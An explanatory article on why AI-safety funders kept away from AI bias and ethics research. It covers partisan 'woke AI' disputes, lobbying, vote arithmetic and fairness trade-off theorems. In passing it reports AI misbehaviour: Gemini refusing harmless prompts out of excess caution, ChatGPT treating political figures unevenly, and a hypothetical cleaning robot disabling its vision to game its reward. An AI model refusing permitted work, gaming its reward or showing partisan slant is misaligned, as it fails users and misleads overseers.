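# Why AI safety funders kept away from AI ethics work: party politics and scientific credibility

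## AI safety, AI ethics and what it means for research to be politically coded

AI safety and AI ethics are both fields of research on the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI safety research aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a system that pursues its own goals, or someone using a system to make a weapon of mass destruction. AI ethics deals with the harms of systems already in use, especially bias, discrimination and lack of accountability. Its best-known part is bias and fairness research, which measures whether AI systems treat groups unequally and looks for ways to correct it. A typical study might test whether a hiring tool passes over qualified women, or whether face recognition fails more often on people with dark skin.

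AI safety and AI ethics get their money from different places. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is the largest catastrophic-risk funder, meaning a donor whose AI grants aim mainly at preventing catastrophe. It pays for most of the grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, a grant adviser renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Many of these donors and grantees come from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per dollar. Support for AI ethics is more scattered and comes from universities, public science agencies, general-purpose foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and technology companies. For example, Google approached the sociologist Ellis Monk for help in making its AI products more inclusive, according to The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025).

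Funders focused on catastrophic risk have mostly stayed away from AI ethics. People explaining this cite two strategic concerns, that work on bias would mark AI safety as a left-wing cause and that it would weaken the field's standing with machine-learning researchers. Funders have said little directly about party politics as a motive, so much of the discussion relies on what grantees recall and what critics infer.

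Distance from AI ethics can take several forms. A donor may turn down a fairness project or never look for one. A call for proposals may list a dozen topics and leave out discrimination. An institute's founders may choose a name and vocabulary that nobody will associate with AI ethics. Outsiders can read a call for proposals or an institute's name, but a grant that nobody made usually leaves no public record. A lack of recorded fairness grants is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy of avoidance, because the donor may have thought other harms were greater, thought the field was already well funded, or never received an application.

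Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the two fields deal with the tension between them: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging, which they recommend. Disengagement is a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, often in the name of neutrality or of getting on with the technical work. Under compartmentalized coexistence, the two sides share conferences and panels but divide the work, one taking fairness and the other alignment (the problem of making an AI system's goals match human ones), without asking how the pieces fit together. The scheme describes researchers, but it also applies to donors. A foundation that never mentions bias has disengaged, while one that praises bias research but funds none of it is practising compartmentalized coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh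 grant that disengagement can reduce friction for a while, but object that it leaves each side with a crude picture of the other.

### Two stereotypes and the people they do not fit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also work on the risks of AI to society attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while companies were already doing harm. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) starts from this dispute and describes the caricatures behind it, capitalising their names to mark them as caricatures. In these caricatures, people in the "Ethics" camp care about inequality, bias and the mistreatment of workers,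 trace these harms to society and regard recent excitement about AI as hype. People in the "Alignment" camp care about human extinction, see it as a technical problem, think the excitement is justified and are motivated by effective altruism.

Many researchers match neither description. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and their answers do not divide neatly into two sets. The names are also misleading. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it wrongly flags. They also note that labeling one camp "ethics" hides the fact that effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy.

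However, some of the disagreement is real. The Alignment side thinks that continued progress will eventually allow people to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while the Ethics side thinks the probability of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. The Alignment side also prioritizes the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the Ethics side prioritizes those who carry the heaviest burdens now. A donor who agrees with the Alignment side on both points could therefore decline to fund bias research without considering party politics.

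The two sides also disagree about money. Researchers on the Ethics side complain that existential risk draws funding and attention away from present harms, and some on the Alignment side dispute that this imbalance exists. Bristow and colleagues report that people in the Alignment camp have dismissed the other side's concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", which shows that the party-political objection was circulating inside the safety community by 2024. But Bristow and colleagues withhold the reference, citing the sensitivity of the subject, so readers cannot check who wrote it or how many people agreed.

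Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 AI ethics and AI safety papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual authors. They used a computer to compare the vocabulary of the titles and abstracts, and one of them then assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

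The ethics papers focus heavily on discrimination, exclusion and toxic content, and bias in automated decisions is their most frequent single topic. The safety papers most often concern badly specified systems, the inability to see what a model is doing, and models that fail when conditions change. Catastrophe is one of many topics in the safety papers, so the corpus is broader than what catastrophic-risk funders mean by AI safety. Both literatures cover opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, but they approach each problem differently. On benchmarks, for instance, ethics papers examine whether a test leads to fair outcomes, while safety papers examine whether it measures a dangerous or uncontrolled ability.

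The language of safety and ethics papers has also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike, which would account for some of this change. They also sorted papers into two fields by venue and laboratory before comparing them, so their map cannot show whether two was the right number of fields. It does show that a funder who wanted to support work of interest to both fields would have had plenty to choose from.

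### Why bias work attracts a party label

A topic is politically coded when the public or politicians treat it as belonging to one party, whatever its content. According to Bristow and colleagues, both the left and the right included people who took uncontrollable AI seriously and people who did not. In September 2024 they judged that this divide had not become entirely partisan, but warned that it might, and that this would lead to deadlock over regulation.

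Bias research is more likely than most technical work to be politically coded. Its subject is the treatment of groups defined by race and sex, and much of its vocabulary (equity, justice, intersectional fairness) comes from the academic and political left. A deeper reason, which would remain if the vocabulary changed, is that measuring bias requires a standard of fair treatment, and reasonable standards conflict.

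Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs. 500 applicants are qualified in group A and 200 in group B. A screening tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected (20%) | 100 | 160 |
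| Total selected | 500 | 320 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The tool is even-handed in its error rates, because a qualified applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group, and so does an unqualified one. But it looks biased against group B when selection rates are compared. It selects 32% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 0.64, which is well under the four-fifths (0.80) that US employment law uses as a rule of thumb for spotting a possibly discriminatory procedure. An employer who looks only at the people selected may conclude that the tool is too lenient towards group B, because four in five of those selected from group A can do the job, compared with one in two from group B.

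Better engineering does not remove the conflict. If the tool passes a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones in both groups, it selects 500*t* + 500*f* people from A and 200*t* + 800*f* from B. These totals are equal only if *t* = *f*, which means the tool passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and so gives the employer no information about who is qualified. A useful tool can therefore select equal numbers from both groups only if its error rates differ between them. To select 500 people from group B, it would have to pass at least 300 of the 800 unqualified applicants there (37.5%, against 20% in group A), even if it passed every qualified one.

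Correcting the last row of the table instead lowers the selection ratio, from 0.64 to 0.40. If the tool still passes 160 qualified people from group B, it can pass only 40 unqualified ones before the qualified share drops below 80%, so B gets 200 places. A tool that made no mistakes would also select 500 people from group A and 200 from B, and would fail the four-fifths test by the same wide margin.

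Someone therefore has to make a choice based on values. People have reason to want the selection rates closer together if they attribute the gap in qualifications to unequal schooling or past exclusion, or suspect that the records used to judge who is qualified are skewed. Those who think an employer owes every applicant the same test, whatever their group, have reason to keep the error rates equal and accept the figure of 0.64. American parties have taken sides on such questions for decades, and now do so over AI. In February 2023 President Biden told federal agencies to use AI in a way that "advances equity", whereas President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it treats as a distortion of AI. Research on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen also involves value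 judgements, but it does not require anyone to decide how to divide jobs between racial groups.

The study of bias is not inherently left-wing. *Danger in the Machine*, published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, defines algorithmic bias much as a fairness researcher would, as systematic outputs that unfairly favour or disfavour a group, and applies that definition to ChatGPT's political biases. The political coding of such research seems to depend more on which groups researchers study and which remedies they propose than on the measurement of bias itself.

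### How "woke AI" became a charge

US conservatives use the label "woke AI" for systems or rules that they see as shaped by progressive ideas on race and gender. The label is about as old as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The chatbot had more than 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*, so many people were soon asking it about politics. That December Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, presented a political complaint about AI as a warning of danger, tweeting: "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly." The Daily Beast, which quotes the tweet, also records his one-word reply, "Concerning", to a claim that ChatGPT would not utter a racial slur even to save millions of people from a nuclear bomb.

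National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke* then brought the charge to a wider audience. It tried out right-wing ideas on the chatbot and accused it of policing "wrongthink". Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone 'Woke'* dates the spread of the accusation to that article, but the Washington Post, in a report quoted by Flux (2023), found the term on right-wing social media slightly earlier, from December. Vice's piece also says that bias against minorities gave rise to "the field of AI safety", so at least one journalist was already merging AI safety with AI ethics while funders were trying to keep them separate.

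The complaint had some basis. Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, reported that the chatbot refused to write a poem on Trump's positive attributes, saying it did not produce partisan content, and then praised Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Two prompts cannot measure a political lean, but anyone could repeat the experiment, and thousands of people tried something similar.

Cohen and Toch (2026), in *Hijacking algorithmic bias*, studied these home-made experiments on X, formerly Twitter, from February to June 2023. According to the summary in Tel Aviv University's *New paper in Information, Communication & Society*, academics had written many of the viral posts on algorithmic bias, in which they compared how a system treats one group with how it treats another. Conservative users made the same kind of comparison but changed the groups, presenting Trump or right-wing opinion in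 general as the injured party. The study covers posts that drew high engagement on one platform, so it provides little evidence of how many Americans thought this way. Its findings do suggest that conservatives took a form of argument from fairness research and used it against that research.

Earlier criticism had been about how a chatbot behaved. Christopher Rufo, the activist who had led the campaign against critical race theory, extended it to government and explicitly to bias research. On 16 February 2023 Biden signed the racial-equity order with the clause on AI, and Rufo told his followers that it contained "a special mandate for woke AI", quoting its instruction to protect the public from "algorithmic discrimination". Fox News (2023) reported similar reactions, including a warning from Colin Wright, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, of an "ideological and social cancer". The same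 day EPIC's *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity* (2023) welcomed the clause as echoing the long-standing concerns of EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, about automated systems in government. EPIC called the new obligations "bold", so it and Rufo agreed that the clause required a lot of federal agencies but disagreed about whether that was good.

Images from Google's chatbot Gemini first illustrated the charge in February 2024. About three weeks after Gemini began generating images of people, users started posting pictures it had made of America's Founding Fathers as Black men, a woman as Pope, and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. According to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), the tool also often failed to fulfil requests for images of white people, and conservative commentators accused Google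 of anti-white bias. Google switched off the generation of images of people on 22 February.

A day later, a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show people of more than one ethnicity in response to requests such as one for football players. The tuning did not account for requests where a range makes no sense, such as one for a historical scene. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. On 27 February the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable".

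Image generators learn from collections in which most of the people are white and most of the doctors are men, and they reproduce the pattern unless corrected. Google tried to fix this real problem with an instruction to diversify that ignored context, which shows poor testing at least as much as ideology. Still, a bias correction in a flagship product had produced plain falsehoods about history, and critics of fairness work could now cite that example instead of arguing from the wording of an executive order.

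Republican politicians repeatedly cited the Gemini episode. Mediaite's *Jim Jordan Vows To Get To The Bottom Of 'Woke' Google AI* (2024) reported that on 2 March Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded information on the Biden administration's role in what the committee called Google's "Woke" Gemini AI. He asked whether officials had colluded with technology companies to censor Americans, which turned a product failure into a question about government power. Vice President JD Vance brought up Gemini's Black George Washington at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in a speech covered by TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*. Trump's order of July 2025 described the episode without naming the product, which TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identified as Gemini.

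By then the phrase "woke AI" had official backing. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, had been attacking "woke AI" for more than a year, and Fortune (2025) described the liberal bias of chatbots as a rallying point for Trump's loudest supporters in the tech industry. The Star reported in April 2025 that Congress had subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta and other companies about their past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to curb "harmful and biased outputs", so companies now had to account for work they had advertised a few years earlier.

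## The argument that bias work would cost AI safety its bipartisan support

The argument for keeping AI safety away from bias research is mainly about votes, and someone who values bias research can still accept it. Its first premise is that rules against catastrophic AI must survive many elections and so need support from both American parties. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010. A president can act alone by executive order, but the next president can revoke it.

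Many Americans see work on AI bias as left-wing, and they can come to see AI safety the same way because both are called safety, the same companies do both, and lawmakers may put both into one bill. If opposing AI safety then becomes part of being a Republican, the argument goes, a senator who privately fears losing control of AI risks a primary challenge by saying so, and better evidence no longer changes votes.

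In its strongest form, the argument holds even if this damage is unlikely. Suppose a funder values a federal law on dangerous AI at 1,000 units of good and a bias programme at 5. The programme then does net harm if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than half a percentage point, however good the research is. Nobody has measured the drop, so funders have to guess it, and a funder who guesses a tenth of a point rather than one point has no reason to avoid bias work. The same calculation would also count against any other grant that annoys either party. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the association really forms and how much it reduces the law's chances if it does.

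Between 2022 and 2026, people made this argument mostly in forum posts and comments, and none of them claimed to speak for a funder.

### From a complaint about filters to a theory of party politics

In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, complained that AI companies were blocking users' requests and calling it safety. The writer thought that censorship has a poor record and that a filter hides a bad output without changing the model that produced it. The writer also argued that if the public associated "AI safety" with refusals to draw famous faces, it would dismiss the people trying to prevent human extinction. The evidence was a handful of tweets found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". The writer proposed that companies admit when they filter to avoid lawsuits, and that researchers use separate terms for reducing bias and for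 reducing existential risk.

That post did not blame either party, but a commenter argued that tens of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians see the technology companies' filters as biased towards the left, and see concern about algorithmic bias as part of the same thing. The commenter concluded that alignment research should distance itself from partisan issues. Someone disputed the left-right reading, replying that people on the left are just as frustrated when a filter blocks sex education or queer topics. The commenter accepted this and admitted dramatising one side's anger. Another reader doubted that a few tweets could show that the public saw the two fields as one, and noted that the quarrel between them was much older than the filters.

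The worry about names had some basis, since Vice later described bias as the origin of "the field of AI safety". The claim about party support was still one reader's estimate of public opinion, and it concerned what companies did to their products. A foundation that pays a university to test hiring software is doing something different from a company that filters its chatbot, so the argument also needs a reason to think that voters or politicians would treat the two alike.

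### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, took its case for AI safety directly to Republicans. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published in November 2024 within two weeks of Trump's election victory, describes the results. Over several months, the company's staff had talked to people from the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. They explained how AI performance grows with scale and how little anyone understands about the inside of a model. They also described security weaknesses at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of intellectual property. AE Studio reports that its listeners repeatedly came to see the matter as serious and then proposed measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute.

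AE Studio blamed both parties for the risk of polarisation. "The left has all-too-often conflated existential risk with concerns about bias," it wrote, while the right might dismiss every safety concern as "woke AI" posturing. It also suggested that Republicans are less prone to "Everything-Bagel" politics, the habit of loading one policy with unrelated goals. This is the clearest statement of the worry about bundling AI safety with other causes from anyone who had lobbied on AI safety.

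But the meetings are weak evidence for the part about bias. AE Studio does not say how many people it met or how many it failed to persuade, and it describes no meeting in which it presented the same risks alongside concerns about discrimination. Its listeners may have responded to the talk of China, or to lobbyists who seemed to be on their side. AE Studio also had an interest in the outcome, since it urged the government to fund neglected approaches to alignment and, as a footnote acknowledges, works on such approaches.

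One of AE Studio's own examples is a letter that, by its description, asked OpenAI about safety procedures rather than bias. Five Democrats and no Republicans had signed it, and AE Studio suspected that members of both parties would have done so six to eight months earlier. If Republicans stayed away for partisan reasons, questions about safety were enough to deter them.

Events also seem to have mattered more than framing. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, recalled that Washington had until recently treated advanced AI as science fiction. He credited the change to the previous month's news about DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a strong, cheap model, and Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. He wrote that policy circles were grappling with advanced AI "for the first time", which is hard to reconcile with the breakthroughs his company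 had reported three months earlier.

AE Studio introduced its advice by saying that more than 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers it had surveyed in spring 2024 did not identify as conservative. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers roughly 125 alignment researchers, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment. Four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative, which is six people out of about 375, or 1.6%.

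Not all of the other 98% were on the left. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, but only about 55% of the alignment researchers did. Most of the rest held other views, and many wrote in their own label. AE Studio found almost all of its respondents by posting on two forums and offering to give $40 to charity for each eligible response, so the sample leaves out people who work on AI risk but do not read those forums. Still, only a very large sampling error could hide a large share of conservatives.

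The survey suggests that AI safety might look left-wing to a Republican aide because of who attends the meeting. Refusing to fund bias research would do little to change that. AE Studio wanted more "genuine conservatives" to explain the risks, rather than people pretending to be conservative, and its own survey indicates that the field has few to send. Pretending can also backfire. Leicht has warned in *Threading the Needle*, a newsletter on AI policy, that obvious political opportunism can hurt the cause with both parties.

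### Keeping a distance without taking sides

AE Studio went beyond keeping its distance from AI ethics by contrasting its own proposals with "less serious attempts to just make AI woke", a phrase that flatters one party at the other's expense. A more cautious contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writing some time after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, called AI ethics "left-coded" and thought that association with it was one of the most likely ways for AI safety to become politicised soon. The contributor recommended that people in AI safety stay neutral, neither joining the same movement as AI ethics nor appearing to oppose it or compete with it for attention.

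The contributor, who claimed no expertise and had used language models to find research, borrowed a theory from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In this theory, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups usually handles an issue in technical terms and changes policy slowly. But a scandal, a disaster or a new moral story can push the issue into open party conflict, where policy changes suddenly and on ideological grounds.

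The contributor's example is American gun control, which was mostly a question of crime prevention before the late 1970s. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members shifted the organisation's focus from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms. Gun policy became a matter of party identity, and state laws then diverged, with some states letting people carry guns without a permit and others allowing courts to take guns from people judged dangerous.

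This history supports the claim that identity can harden positions on an issue, but not the claim that an issue can become partisan by association. Gun policy became partisan through a fight over guns, not through a link to a neighbouring cause. Agreement can also survive polarisation, as it has on guns, where majorities in both parties still want to keep them from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. The contributor expected that even a hostile party would accept some AI safety measures. How bad polarisation would be therefore depends on how much law a person thinks is necessary. It would be tolerable for someone who wants companies to report accidents, but probably not for someone who wants a worldwide limit on computing power.

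Other forum members doubted that the movement's choice of allies mattered much. One argued that AI safety advocates had simply taken technical proposals to the officials in office, who happened to work for President Biden, and that Republicans turned against the proposals because his administration adopted them. Another expected AI to become partisan by 2028 whatever effective altruists did, because American politics divides over any issue that enough voters care about. On that view, it is better to pass laws quietly while few people are paying attention. Neither commenter offered data, but both explanations fit AE Studio's story of the letter to OpenAI at least as well as the idea that people confused AI safety with bias work.

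### The objection to a second cause

By 2026 the argument had widened from bias to politics in general. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay from that year, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect the asteroid, but she also tweets about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people who see her spending attention on it wonder how real the asteroid threat is.

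The essay separates "load-bearing politics", which a movement must engage in to reach its aims, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. Licensing, treaties and control of computing power are load-bearing for AI safety. An advocate's opinions on housing, immigration, feminism or the Middle East are a hobby, and they make the whole movement less credible to people who do not already agree. The essayist wants safety organisations to endorse nobody except perhaps over AI safety itself, public figures to keep their other causes private, and the movement to cultivate champions in both parties.

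*You're an AI expert, not an influencer* explains how one person's political opinion could hurt everyone else in AI safety. In its invented example, an expert named Steve posts against the "Worm" party and later needs that party's leaders to listen to his warnings about extinction. The post does little harm until AI companies show it to those leaders to avoid answering his warnings. The companies can also use it against his colleagues by claiming that everyone in AI safety is anti-Worm.

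Neither piece lists bias research among the distractions, but Winga, who says he has never been an effective altruist, extended their argument to it in a forum comment. He thought the effort to stop AIs "saying bad words" had almost nothing to do with research on superintelligence safety and was hurting that research. His complaint is similar to the 2022 one about filters, and it also concerns how companies restrict their chatbots.

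The essay's test does not settle whether funders should support bias research. To a donor whose only aim is to prevent extinction, a fairness grant looks like an unrelated side interest. But if the sponsors of an AI bill will not proceed without protection against discrimination, supporting that protection becomes necessary to pass the bill. A grant is also less visible than a tweet, and foundations normally have several causes. Open Philanthropy had funded work on housing and criminal-justice reform, so a strict rule against second causes would have ruled out much more than bias research.

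### What a bias clause could do to a Senate vote

Adding a bias requirement to an AI safety bill could lose it the Republican votes it needs. For example, a bill requiring tests of the most dangerous AI models might have the support of 47 Democrats and 18 Republicans, and need 60 votes to go forward. If a sponsor then added a clause requiring companies to check their models for racial bias, and six Republicans withdrew, the bill would have 59 votes and fail.

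A majority of the Senate would still support the bill, but 59 votes are not enough to end debate. The clause could also win votes, as the lower half of this table shows.

| Hypothetical bill | Democrats | Republicans | Total | Reaches 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 47 Democrats content, no bias clause | 47 | 18 | 65 | Yes |
| Clause added, six Republicans leave | 47 | 12 | 59 | No |
| Six Democrats hold out for a clause | 41 | 18 | 59 | No |
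| Clause added, those six return, four Republicans leave | 47 | 14 | 61 | Yes |

In the first case, all 47 Democrats in the chamber already support the bill, so the clause can't gain any Democratic votes. In the second pair, the bill fails without the clause. A strategist therefore has to know who is holding out and why, and can't rely on a general rule against bias provisions. Attacking bias research to please Republicans is also risky, because losing six offended Democrats would sink the original bill.

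Few bills reach a vote of the whole Senate. Most die in committee or because the leader never schedules them. Members often fight over a bill's wording in committee, as they did with AI bills in one Senate committee in July 2024. One hostile chairman can matter more than six wavering senators, so a bad reputation is more dangerous in one respect, because it only has to put off one person.

The example is also about bundling a clause into a bill. Senators vote on the bill's text, and a foundation's fairness grant isn't part of that text. For the grant to lose the bill the same six votes, somebody would have to tell the senators about it and persuade them that it revealed the bill's real purpose.

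### The comparison with climate change

People who make this argument fear the example of climate change most. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* points out that the issue polarised even though climate campaigners had a universal message about saving the planet for everyone's children. It puts industry first among the reasons, because companies threatened by carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades and billions making climate look like a left-wing hobby. Second, the left already liked the remedies, which were regulation and international coordination. Third, the activists' other causes confirmed the suspicion that climate policy was part of a package.

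The essay offers no evidence for that third cause, and the order of events gives it only modest support. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Coal, oil and car companies were lobbying against such a treaty, and the senators' stated objections were about cost and fairness between countries. By June 2009, when the House passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, only eight Republicans voted for it. The best-known attempt to bundle climate with other causes, the Green New Deal resolution, came in 2019 and included guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. It may have widened the split between the parties, but it can't have caused it, because the parties were already split in the House vote ten years earlier.

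Activists had other causes before 2019, so the dates do not completely rule out their influence. Party leaders are another possible explanation, since voters often take their position on an unfamiliar issue from politicians they already trust or dislike. Al Gore, a Democratic vice president and presidential candidate, was for years the most famous American climate advocate. This explanation resembles the one about Biden and AI safety, and it does not depend on anyone taking up a second cause. The right also does not oppose climate action everywhere. A reader of the essay replied that almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support it.

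The campaign to protect the ozone layer is a better test, because many of the same environmental groups took part while also pursuing the same other causes. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals by 83 votes to 0. The evidence of damage was clear and immediate, and the chemical industry helped to work out a solution. The remedy was also much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, so industry's attitude was not the only difference between the ozone and climate campaigns. But the activists' other causes did not prevent agreement on ozone, which suggests that opposition from companies that would lose money under AI safety proposals is a greater threat to bipartisan support than a grant for bias research.

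## The argument that bias work would weaken standing with machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers build the systems that catastrophic-risk funders worry about and do much of the work of making them safer. Funders therefore have reason to care what researchers think of AI safety, regardless of what Congress thinks. People who argue that bias work would hurt the field's reputation with researchers often conflate three claims. The first is that AI safety had to look like ordinary technical research before anybody would take it seriously. The second is that researchers saw disputes about bias as political and would avoid a field that took part in them. The third is that calling bias work "safety" made the word meaningless.

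One of these claims could be true while another is false. For example, fairness research could be highly technical and still put researchers off, and AI safety could share its name with bias work without losing anyone's respect. Most people who have argued about these claims in public are researchers and forum members, not funders.

### Recasting catastrophe as accidents

By 2016 much of the public discussion of AI risk was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) focused instead on accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design. Amodei, Olah and their four co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tended to lead to imprecise speculation.

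"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by what the designer got wrong, and illustrates most of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer may give the robot the wrong goal. It may then knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases, or switch off its vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess. Sometimes the goal is right but takes too much time to check, as when the robot must tell rubbish from lost property and cannot ask the owner about every item. The learning process can also go wrong. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or bring habits it learned in an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

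The vase example shows how this turned a general worry into a research problem. A robot could be penalised according to how far the room is from its starting state, but it would then also try to stop people from changing anything. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that went limp while carrying a heavy box would drop it. A researcher could work on this without believing in superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each type of accident. They expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable.

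"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distanced itself somewhat from the study of superintelligence, rather than from work on bias. Under the heading "Futurist Community", it credited the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with studying the long-term risks, but added that MIRI worked at a more philosophical level and had not focused much on modern machine learning.

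Amodei and colleagues were much warmer about fairness. In the introduction they wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", and that their own paper dealt with another class of problem. Near the end they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics. They described the fairness problem as how to make sure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate, and cited six papers. They thought research on all these topics had "both urgency and great promise" and would probably overlap with their own.

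Some of the overlap is already in the paper. One of its examples of an accident is a language model that produces offensive text while rating it harmless with high confidence. One of its proposed experiments, which a fairness researcher might also have suggested, is to build a speech recogniser that detects when it is performing badly, for instance on accented speech.

*Concrete Problems* is therefore good evidence that some leading researchers thought AI safety needed a technical form, but it gives no sign that they thought fairness would undermine it. Praise for a neighbouring field is easy to give, though, and the paper still left fairness to other people. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) did much the same, mentioning a "large ecosystem" of work on privacy, fairness and ethics but leaving it aside "for purposes of scope". Scope is a normal reason to leave something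 out of a paper, but it does not explain why a donor able to make hundreds of grants would leave it out too.

The technical approach also had critics among AI ethics researchers. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the original paper's problems with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its supervisor was looking at a phone. Uber already had a safeguard against absent supervisors, because managers could check on their drivers, but the managers rarely used it. According to Raji and Dobbe, federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

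Raji and Dobbe accepted that the technical vocabulary captured a range of real problems, but objected that it concentrated on what a developer can control and missed companies, users and differences in power. If they are right, a style of research that impressed machine-learning researchers could look naive to people who investigate accidents.

### Fairness had theorems too

Leading theorists were working on bias in 2016, which suggests that researchers did not regard it as mere politics. Three months after *Concrete Problems* appeared, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved one of the best-known results in the field. Kleinberg and Raghavan were computer scientists at Cornell, and Mullainathan was an economist at Harvard.

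They started from a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists had found that it more often gave Black defendants a higher risk label than they deserved, and white defendants a lower one. Other analysts replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% are arrested again.

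Kleinberg and colleagues showed that both sides could be right. They set out three conditions that a fair score might have to meet. The score should be calibrated within each group, the average score of people who will be arrested again should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who will not. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same re-arrest rate.

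An invented example shows why. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups, and police will arrest 60 from group 1 again and 30 from group 2. If the scores are calibrated, each group's scores must add up to the number of its members arrested again, counting a score of 70% as 0.7. Suppose also that those arrested again have an average score of 70% in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
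|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 60 | 30 |
| Total of all scores, if calibrated | 60 | 30 |
| Part belonging to those arrested again (average 70%) | 42 | 21 |
| Part left for everyone else | 18 | 9 |
| Number of other people | 40 | 70 |
| Their average score | 45% | 13% |

Among people who will stay out of trouble, those in group 1 look much more dangerous than those in group 2. The 70 such people in group 2 would need a total of 31.5 points to have the same average of 45%, but the whole group has only 30.

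The general proof is short. Let *p* be the share of a group that police arrest again, *y* the average score of those people and *x* the average score of the rest. Calibration requires (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *y* is 1 and *x* is 0.

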